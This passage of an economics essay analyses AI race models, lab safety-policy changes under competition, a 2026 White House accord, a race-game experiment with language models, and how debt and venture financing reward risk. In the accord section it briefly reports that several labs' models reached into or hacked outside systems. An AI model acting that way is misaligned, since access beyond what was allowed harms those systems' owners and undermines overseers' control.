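Polborn and Armstrong's group disagree about how adding labs affects safety because they make different assumptions about when a careless lab causes a disaster. In the Armstrong group's earlier model, a careless lab causes one only if it wins. Adding labs makes each one less likely to win and so gives it less reason to be careful, while a shortcut still improves its chances by the same amount if nobody's skill is known. In Polborn's model, a careless lab can cause a catastrophe whether or not it wins, and it suffers about as much from that catastrophe however many rivals it has. Adding labs instead reduces the benefit of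 a shortcut, because a small improvement is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

Polborn's assumption seems more realistic in one respect, since a lab in fifth place could still lose control of a dangerous model. But Polborn also assumes that all labs face the same threshold, so ten equally careless labs are no more dangerous than one. If the labs in the α = 3 column made the same choices but their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from 13 percent with two labs to 23 percent with ten.

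A year later, Polborn co-wrote a paper that reached the opposite conclusion about competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays it. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

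An important difference between Polborn's two models is that only the 2026 version has a fixed budget. In the 2025 version, loosening a restriction uses no resources, and a new competitor takes none from the others. In the 2026 version, money spent on speed can't be spent on safety, and dividing the fixed total among more firms leaves each with less. A fixed total doesn't exactly fit the case of a new lab that brings its own investors and chips, because the lab would increase the total.

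### When more resources make a race safer

According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more money and computing power always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are racing. Up to a critical number of firms, the extra resources make AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe, but beyond that number they make one more likely.

The winner can expect to gain from AGI if the number of firms racing is below a critical number. Above it, each firm puts so little into safety that even the winner should expect to lose, but the firms still race.

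Restricting access to chips could therefore backfire if only a few labs are competing. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and giving them enough support to work on safety as well as capability, according to an account of the research by the researchers' university, UChicago Harris (2026). The researchers also see a role for a cautious public project, and for firms that can convincingly commit to moving slowly, since rivals should respond by slowing down too. Most other race models can't test the claim about resources, because their labs have no budget to divide. Polborn's 2025 model and both of Fudenberg and Koh's models leave out the direct cost of development.

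### Why a greater danger may not stop a race

Firms may race towards something they expect to lose from, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. Tan (2026) builds a model around this idea in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy it successfully takes nearly everything, but a catastrophe hurts both equally.

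Suppose that deployment has a 20 percent chance of disaster whichever lab deploys, that a disaster would cost each lab $1 trillion, and that the winner's prize is $100 billion. A lab that deploys first can expect to gain $80 billion from the prize and lose $200 billion from the risk, a net loss of $120 billion. If it lets its rival go first, it can expect to lose the same $200 billion and gain nothing. Deploying first is therefore better by $80 billion, although both labs would prefer that neither deployed. If a disaster would cost each lab $10 trillion instead, deploying first is still better by $80 billion.

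Tan calls this the cancellation effect, and uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss. A larger potential disaster widens this region because more deployments then carry an expected loss, but neither player is more likely to hold back. Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not work as warnings, since the prize for being first would remain.

The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the rival will deploy no matter what the lab does. If holding back gave the lab in the example a 41 percent chance of persuading its rival to hold back too, waiting would be the better choice. With a $10 trillion disaster, a 5 percent chance would be enough, so the size of the disaster matters again once holding back might persuade the rival to do the same. The second assumption is that both labs are equally dangerous. If the rival's deployment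 had only a 10 percent chance of disaster, the lab would lose an average of $100 billion by waiting and $120 billion by deploying, so it should let the rival win.

Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. In Tan's model, the players are already racing, and each assumes the other will accelerate.

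Tan finds two ways to eliminate the suicide region. One is to make the lab that causes a disaster liable for the harm to both labs. In the example, an extra penalty of more than $400 billion would make waiting the better choice, but a lab that had just lost $1 trillion might be unable to pay it. The other is to have the winner share the prize. An equal split would remove the $80 billion advantage of deploying first, and the labs could agree to it before anyone knew who would win.

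### When labs stop or slow down together

In *Racing to Ruin*, danger does restrain labs, because they can respond to each other. Two labs make their technology steadily more powerful until each decides to stop for good, and each sees immediately when the other stops. Every advance at the frontier could cause a disaster that would end both labs' profits, and this risk disappears once both have stopped.

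A lab whose rival has stopped will take the next step only if the step would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the step's chance of causing a disaster. Suppose the step would raise a lab's profits by 3 percent if it alone took it, mostly by taking the rival's customers, but by only 1 percent if both labs did. If the chance of disaster is 2 percent, both labs would be better off if neither took the step, but either would take it if the other stopped. Once the risk passes 3 percent, a lab can safely stop, because it knows its rival will see that it has stopped and do the same.

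Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to calculate lower and upper limits on how far the technology advances. It goes at least as far as a lab without serious competition would take it, and no further than where a lab would stop if it believed its rival was about to stop too. Stronger competition for market share raises the upper limit, and greater danger lowers both limits. In one of their examples, labs with fixed market shares stop when the disaster rate reaches 0.3 per unit of time, but may continue until it reaches 0.8 if their shares depend on technology.

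*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two labs that can slow down, pause and start again. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g, lower than the labs' top speed of 1. There is no danger until the more advanced lab passes the threshold. The danger then grows or stays constant as that lab gets further ahead of it. A lab's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and fall at a rate β with its rival's.

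The result depends on how dangerous it is to race, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a single rate, λ.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), labs that start level can't sustain a slowdown, because even racing together pays better than keeping pace with safety.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a lab gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.
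- Between these values, either outcome is possible, and each lab's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

In a numerical example from the middle range, two labs that start level earn 16 percent more if both slow down than if both race. But a lab with a small lead loses about 1.5 percent if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so neither lab would slow down alone.

Faster safety research makes a slowdown easier to sustain, mainly because labs gain less by moving faster than it does. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half the labs' top speed, and only 0.1 and 0.2 if it advances at nine tenths. Public money for safety research could therefore help labs restrain themselves as well as make their AI systems safer. But safety in this model advances on its own, and labs don't have to choose between funding it and moving faster. The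 model is therefore better suited to studying when labs will wait for safety research than how much of it they will fund.

### What labs know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that labs take more risks when they know how skilled their rivals are, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that labs cooperate more easily when they can see what their rivals are doing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, labs choose their precautions once and can't respond to one another, so they can use the information only to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, labs can also use it to reward a rival's restraint or respond when the rival speeds up.

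Labs find it harder to hold back when they cannot see each other's latest models. Suppose two labs have agreed to advance at half speed, but each sees the other's progress only when the other releases a model, six months after building it. A lab that secretly raced would gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed, and could keep that lead even if the rival then raced too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a long enough delay in seeing rivals' progress makes cooperation impossible at intermediate levels of danger, but if the danger is great enough, labs can sustain a slowdown however long the delay. Outside evaluators who work inside a lab could shorten the delay.

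Delays in learning that a rival has stopped have an even worse effect in *Racing to Ruin*. If a lab stops and its rival takes a long time to find out, the lab falls behind and remains exposed to the rival's risks until then. Both labs may therefore race until disaster is certain. Faster detection rules out this outcome, but it also gives each lab an incentive to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

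Distrust adds to the problem, because a lab may suspect that its rival would never stop. When that suspicion is strong, both labs race to disaster even if each was in fact willing to stop. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring helps only once news travels fast enough. Before that point, it can make an early stop harder to achieve, because labs lose less by waiting for confirmation.

Labs need to know whether a rival has slowed down, but knowing exactly how far ahead or behind the rival is could encourage them to put less effort into safety. An outside evaluator could in principle confirm that a lab was keeping an agreement without revealing everything the lab's models could do.

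### Waiting for a rival to launch first

Competition can also make a lab too slow to release a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each with an AI product that might be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm can either launch its product or test it privately, which gives an imperfect indication of safety. A launch reveals whether the product is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws it, which prevents further harm. A firm that launches before its rival gets a larger market share, and it pays for only part of any harm it causes.

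If private tests are accurate, two competing firms learn little from launching early, and their combined profits would be higher if both waited. But each may launch early anyway to get ahead of the other. If the tests are poor and the products are very similar, a firm can learn almost everything it needs from its rival's launch. Each may then wait for the other to take the risk, even when their combined profits would be highest if both launched right away.

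The outcome depends partly on how likely a product is to be unsafe. As that likelihood rises, the firms go from launching too early to waiting too long for each other, judged by their combined profits. When it is higher still, neither firm would launch in the first period even if they cooperated.

Firms are more likely to launch prematurely when their products are similar, because a head start is worth most when the rival's product will also prove safe and stay on the market. Sometimes each firm launches only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the fear of missing out. A race can therefore begin even when each firm would have been content to wait if the other did.

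This kind of waiting makes sense only if a firm can survive its rival's mistake and learn from it. In this model, the harm ends when the firm withdraws the product. Tan's players gain nothing by letting a rival go first, because the rival's failure would ruin them both. Labs might therefore let others test the market for an unreliable office assistant but race to build a system that could give one of them lasting control of the industry.

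Liability alone wouldn't necessarily make firms launch at the right time. Choi and colleagues find that a firm with no competitors launches at the best time for society only if the share of the harm it pays for matches its share of the benefit. If customers gain $2 for each dollar of the firm's profit, for example, the firm should pay for a third of the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would delay useful products too long. Even with the right liability rule, two competing firms could launch too early because each would want to be first.

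### Why competition often makes products safer

Competition has helped make many products safer because customers can leave a careless company, which seems to be evidence against all these models. Trout accepts that competition should encourage AI companies to prevent many kinds of accident, but argues that the companies neglect catastrophic risks and largely seem to plan to deal with them when they arise.

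Whether competition favors careful or careless labs depends on who bears the harm. Suppose that a dollar of testing prevents $3 of harm, and that one lab does the testing while its rival doesn't. If the harm would fall on customers who can tell which product is safer, the tested product costs $1 more to make but is worth $3 more to them, so the careful lab wins. If the harm would fall on strangers, the two products are equally useful to customers, and the careless lab can charge less. Both effects are stronger when customers can switch easily. In a race to be first, the lab that tests less also gets the more powerful product to buyers sooner.

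Both effects can operate at once. In the invented example, each dollar spent on safety costs the lab that dollar plus another dollar in lost prize value. If that spending also makes the product visibly more reliable and wins the lab $1.50 in profit from rivals' customers, the net cost is only 50 cents. The lab then spends $6.0 billion a year on safety, compared with $4.6 billion without any competition, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 0.1 percent. If customers gain nothing from the precautions, the lab doesn't earn the extra $1.50 and spends $3.2 billion.

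If labs had to pay for the harm they cause to strangers, competition would again favor safety, at least for moderate accidents, because a careless lab would have higher costs than a careful one. But if the risk is a catastrophe too large for any lab to pay for, the careless lab could still have lower costs and finish first.

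## What labs have done under competitive pressure

If the race models are right, we would expect a lab to keep a precaution while it barely slows the lab down or while rivals take it too, and to drop it when it puts the lab at a disadvantage. This is hard to test because nobody can see what the same lab would have done without rivals. The public evidence consists mainly of safety policies, statements to investors and a voluntary agreement, and most of it has more than one plausible explanation.

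### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. It committed Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI advanced faster than its ability to meet those requirements, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise covered deployment as well as development, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

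Anthropic dropped this promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from the more demanding measures it thinks the whole industry should take. The policy says of these measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

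- Its tests gave unclear answers. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety proposals had made little progress at the federal level.
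- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic argues in the policy itself that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

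Anthropic seems to have changed its view of how much good a lone pause would do. It didn't claim that its models had become safer, and its account of the biology tests suggests the opposite. Competition matters even to the argument about security, because a lab without rivals could wait until adequate protection existed. But Anthropic was acting in advance. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful developers moved ahead, had not yet arisen.

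The timing of Anthropic's decision fits what a profit-maximising lab would do. Anthropic activated an earlier set of safeguards in May 2025 and says it did so at reasonable cost. It gave up the promise before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to become much harder. A lab that cared only about safety, but thought that pausing alone was useless, might have done the same, so we can't infer the motive from the timing.

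Under the new policy, Anthropic also promises less than it thinks is needed. For a model that could help a team of experts make new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong case that even well-funded attackers couldn't steal or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of use. This gap can't be converted into an amount of missing safety spending, since some of the recommended security may need a government's help.

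Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments. Many also came to expect that the company would make some effort on safety but nothing that interfered much with its business. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. It also reports on its models' risks every three to six months. These reports make a shortfall easier to see, but the goals aren't binding. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by May 26.

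### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, has allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

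A reasonable argument for this clause is that OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing dangerous help if criminals can already get it from a rival's model. But by that argument, a lapse at one lab becomes a reason for a lapse at another. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards and wanted to be able to respond. It doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard for this reason.

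Anthropic has made promises that would counter competitive pressure. If it is clearly ahead in developing highly capable models, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can already make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

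Promises like these could help labs restrain each other, because a careful rival has less to fear from slowing down. But they don't cover a close race against a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown, where the theory predicts some of the worst risk-taking. Anthropic also admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the company rules out slowing down unilaterally, and its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, but it also warns that it may become less able to measure alignment.

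Companies list many risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast. The statement about rivals is more informative because it describes Anthropic's strategy. But the company also had reason to stress competition when asking investors to fund an expensive plan.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

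1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

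The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense but creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The competing labs accepted the same broad precautions at the same time, which reduces the disadvantage to any one of them. They also had other reasons to sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems, and a White House ceremony was a chance to repair their reputations and perhaps avoid stricter rules. On the day of the signing, as Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began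 hacking outside systems. The executives may have been responding to commercial pressure, or they may have honestly believed the warnings were wrong.

Wheeler (2026) points out in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. It also sets no penalties and no limit on how fast labs develop their models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* argues that the accord therefore won't slow the race, because a lab gains as much as before from going faster.

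The paper illustrates this with a model of three labs moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. If a rule made them all raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance would still be 54 percent. If they instead agreed on the research pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4 percent. The 75 percent figure is an assumption taken from a scenario, and delay has a large benefit in the model because safety knowledge keeps accumulating while labs wait. The results show how an agreement on safety work could leave most of the danger in place, but they don't predict what this accord will do.

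Under the accord, outside auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals learn nothing from the audits. The audits could still help labs verify each other's restraint later, because the accord gets labs used to letting evaluators in.

### An experiment with people and language models

Policies and agreements show little about how a decision-maker would behave if only the risk or the rival's behaviour changed, but an experiment can vary these directly. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a simplified AI race in August 2026 and compared their choices with those of 341 people from an earlier study by Domingos and Han.

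Two players each run a company. In every round, both choose at the same time between safe development, which moves a company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves it by 1.5. A safe player earns 1 point for the round if the rival is also safe and 0.6 if the rival is unsafe. An unsafe player earns 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. The race has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

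The company that is further ahead at the end wins 100 points. If they tie, each gets 50. A winner then risks a setback that would wipe out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. A company that finishes behind faces no such risk and keeps its points from the rounds.

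The table shows what these rules imply for a player's average score in a nine-round race.

| Player's choices and rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe, against a rival that is always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always unsafe, against a rival that is always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival that is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

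At the two higher risk levels, both players do much better if they stay safe than if they race throughout. But a player can beat a rival that always stays safe by taking a single unsafe round, so each is tempted to take one. At the lowest risk level, racing leaves the players no worse off overall.

Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The language models varied widely:

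| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Domingos and Han found no clear difference between people's choices at the middle and highest risk levels, although a model in which more successful strategies spread through a population predicts that unsafe choices will fall from 98 percent to 2 percent between them. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to choose unsafe development when their rival had just done so and when they were behind. Race models predict that labs will respond the same way.

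The language models' choices are weaker evidence. When Pham and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Swapping the code letters for the two choices could change how it played. When GPT-5-nano was ahead or tied in races with three to five players, it chose unsafe development in 6 percent of rounds if its instructions described a cautious executive, and in 63 percent if they described one who liked risk. Adding players had no consistent effect across models.

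Even the results from human participants are weak evidence of how often a real lab would cut corners, because the researchers invented the payoffs. In the game, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could also hurt rivals and people who had no part in the race. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to competition, but not whether they would ignore harm to others.

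### Releases that labs delayed or restricted

Competition hasn't stopped labs from taking costly precautions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks that year, though most such measures were voluntary. Anthropic says its original safety policy encouraged other companies to adopt such frameworks, an effect it calls a "race to the top". It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

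Labs have also held models back. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights, saying it needed more safety tests. A developer can't recall such a model once people have copies. OpenAI released the model in early August.

These cases fit a version of the theory in which labs take precautions that do little harm to their business, and rule out the simplest version, in which competition drives safety effort to zero. OpenAI's delay lasted only weeks, and few customers want a chatbot's help with biological weapons. Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 probably hurt its business much more, because OpenAI's ChatGPT reached the public first. But Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after rivals had caught up, and explained that the gap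 between Claude and what was already public had narrowed.

OpenAI has also put off selling shares to the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reports. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it could wait and still raise money.

### The argument for staying at the front

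Labs have a public-spirited reason to keep up with their rivals. Anthropic argues that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. A leading lab can study the most dangerous models directly, show that a safeguard is practical, and speak to governments with more authority.

Whether this justifies racing depends largely on what would happen without the careful lab. In the invented example, suppose the careful lab spends the $7.8 billion a year on safety that is best for society, which leaves a 0.04 percent risk that it causes a catastrophe. Suppose also that it has only one rival, which would spend $4.6 billion if left alone and have a 0.2 percent risk. Competition from the careful lab cuts the rival's spending to $3.2 billion and doubles its risk to 0.4 percent. Total risk is then about 0.44 percent, more than twice the 0.2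 percent if the careful lab stayed out. The careful lab's research and example would have to cut the rival's risk by 60 percent to bring the total back to 0.2 percent.

Now suppose that two less careful rivals would race each other anyway, each with a 0.4 percent risk. If the careful lab doesn't intensify their race, it adds only 0.04 percentage points to their combined risk of 0.8 percent. It then does more good than harm if it reduces its rivals' risk by more than 5 percent.

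Several well-funded labs are already competing, so the second case is probably closer to the truth today, and the argument for staying at the front is plausible. But a lab seeking profit would also try to stay at the front, so acting on the argument is weak evidence of a lab's motives. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead would be a better test, because keeping it would cost the company money at a time when no rival was pressuring it to move faster.

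## How venture financing and winner-take-all markets reward risk-taking

Even a lab with no close rival can have reason to gamble, because its decision-makers may gain more from a success than they lose from a failure. The economists Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave the classic account of this convex payoff, using the example of a company that has borrowed money. Its shareholders keep everything the company is worth above what it owes, but can lose only their shares. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker with mostly borrowed money.

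### A gamble that pays the owners

Suppose a lab owes lenders $60 billion and can either launch its next model carefully or rush it. A careful launch would make the lab worth $100 billion for certain. A rushed launch would have a 30 percent chance of making it worth $200 billion and a 70 percent chance of leaving it worth $20 billion.

| Billions of dollars | Careful launch | Rushed launch succeeds | Rushed launch fails | Rushed launch on average |
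|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners get | 40 | 140 | 0 | 42 |
| Lenders get | 60 | 60 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 20 | 74 |

On average, rushing gains the owners $2 billion and costs the lenders $28 billion, so the lab's total value falls by $26 billion. Without debt, the owners would choose the careful launch, worth $100 billion, over the rushed one, worth $74 billion on average. With these odds, rushing benefits the owners only if the lab owes more than about $57 billion. If it owed $80 billion, rushing would raise their average return from $20 billion to $36 billion.

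Debt can also discourage owners from paying for precautions. Jensen and Meckling credit Stewart Myers with showing that a company in debt may turn down a worthwhile investment because the benefit would go to its lenders. Suppose lenders would bear half of the $1 trillion that the lab in the invented example would lose in a catastrophe. Its owners pay for the precautions but count only $500 billion of the loss, so they spend $3.2 billion a year on safety instead of $4.6 billion, and the probability of catastrophe doubles to 0.4 percent.

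The rushed launch wastes $26 billion even if it hurts only people who chose to lend to the lab, so stricter liability for harm to outsiders wouldn't prevent it. The cap on damages is a different problem, because it leaves outsiders with harm that a lab can't pay for.

Lenders can also protect themselves in ways that strangers can't. Ignoring interest, if they expect a rushed launch, they will lend only $32 billion in return for a promise to repay $60 billion. The owners then bear the $26 billion loss and would gain from a binding promise to be careful. Lenders often write conditions into contracts, such as limits on dividends or further borrowing. But Jensen and Meckling point out that conditions covering every risky decision would be so detailed that the lenders would practically have to run the company.

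### Venture funds and stock options

A venture fund invests other people's money in young companies. Its manager typically gets a yearly fee and about 20 percent of any profit, but doesn't have to cover losses. Suppose a fund paid $10 billion for a tenth of a lab that has no debt and faces the same two launches. A careful launch leaves the stake worth $10 billion, so the manager earns no share of profit. A rushed launch has a 30 percent chance of doubling the stake, which would bring the manager $2 billion. Rushing earns the manager $600 million on average, but leaves the fund's investors with an average of $6.8 billion instead of $10 billion.

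The manager's incentive changes if the fund has already made large profits elsewhere and calculates the manager's share on all its investments together. A loss on the lab then reduces that share too, so rushing costs the manager $520 million on average. Fees also weaken the incentive to gamble. *The Economics of Private Equity Funds* (Metrick and Yasuda, 2010) estimated that about two thirds of fund managers' expected revenue doesn't depend on performance.

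A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose the price is set when the lab is worth $100 billion, and a careful launch would leave the lab's value unchanged while a successful rushed launch would raise it. The option then pays only if the lab rushes and succeeds. But an employee whose option was priced when the lab was worth $1 billion already has a large gain, and would lose much of it if the launch failed. Options therefore encourage gambling most when the lab is worth about as much as when it granted them, and much less after its value has multiplied.

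Venture returns are very uneven. Correlation Ventures studied 21,640 venture financings from 2004 to 2013 and found that about 65 percent lost money, while about 4 percent returned at least ten times the amount invested. Chris Dixon of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in *The Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital* (2015) that about 6 percent of the investments in another large dataset produced about 60 percent of the returns.

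Uneven returns don't by themselves make an investor reckless. A fund that owned ordinary shares and bore its full share of losses would still prefer the careful launch, because it is worth more on average. Funds do have reason to back many bold projects and accept that most will fail. That is usually good for society when a failed company costs only its investors' money, but it is much more worrying if a failure could harm millions of people.

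### Markets where the leader takes most of the profit

A market can make a lab's payoff convex even if the lab has no debt and its managers own ordinary shares. Suppose the leading lab earns $100 billion and the runner-up $10 billion. If the runner-up is careful, it stays second. If it rushes, it has a 20 percent chance of taking first place and an 80 percent chance of earning nothing, so its expected profit is $20 billion. Rushing doubles the runner-up's expected profit but lowers the two labs' combined expected profit from $110 billion to $102 billion, because most of its gain from taking first place would come at the leader's expense.

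The leader would be foolish to take a gamble with the same odds, since it already has the $100 billion. The runner-up would also be careful if second place were worth $30 billion. The danger here comes mainly from labs that have fallen behind and can expect to earn little if they don't catch up. In the race for the prize, by contrast, even the leader may cut precautions to stay ahead.

### Whether such incentives change behaviour

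Studies of other companies suggest that convex payoffs can increase risk-taking, though not always. *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) used the fixed schedules of multi-year pay plans to separate the effect of options from the reasons companies grant them. When chief executives received 10 percent more new options, their companies' share prices became about 3 to 4 percent more volatile, mostly because the companies borrowed more.

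The evidence is mixed on whether debt makes companies take more risk. In 1991 a Delaware court ruled that directors of companies near insolvency had duties to creditors as well as shareholders. Becker and Strömberg found in *Fiduciary Duties and Equity-Debtholder Conflicts* (2012) that companies affected by the ruling then took less risk, as the theory predicts. But Gilje found in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016) that oil and gas companies drilled a smaller share of risky exploratory wells when their debts grew relative to their assets. The reduction was larger at companies with stricter loan conditions, which suggests that lenders can often restrain borrowers.

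None of these studies covers AI labs, and they measure risk by outcomes such as share-price swings and dry wells, which are very different from catastrophe. They make it plausible that financing affects how much risk a lab takes, but we can't infer from them how much it affects safety spending.

### Computing commitments as debt

Labs have promised to buy enormous amounts of computing power. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic had signed commitments of $895 billion by early November. It owes at least $276 billion of this to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can leave those three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them, though it can also drop some Microsoft capacity if it never arrives. By contrast, from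 early 2027 either side can cancel Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice.

A fixed bill for computing power resembles debt because suppliers have a right to be paid before shareholders get anything. But Anthropic gets capacity in return, which is valuable while demand is strong. The bill becomes most like debt if demand collapses and the capacity is worth much less than it costs. Anthropic has little protection against this because many of its customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The company told investors what it must do to meet its commitments: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

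Some of the borrowing is actual debt. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Interest is added to the debt at 9 percent a year, or 13 percent for notes issued during a breach of the agreement. Jensen and Meckling would expect lenders to demand this sort of protection.

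Anthropic still has far more to lose than the indebted lab in the example. Its shares were worth about $1.4 trillion in early December (Dina 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Even if all $895 billion of its commitments counted as debt, they would be 39 percent of the combined value of its shares and commitments, below the 57 percent at which rushing becomes worthwhile in the example. Anthropic would reach that level if its shares lost about half their value and its commitments stayed the same. Other gambles would have different thresholds, so this is only a rough guide.

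OpenAI is in a weaker position. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion of signed contracts for OpenAI, most with no published cancellation terms. AIStockWire is a small news site, and its total includes some maximum amounts as well as firm commitments.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Signed computing commitments | $895 billion | about $730 billion |
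| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | about $13.5 billion |
| Value of the company | $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion (sought) |

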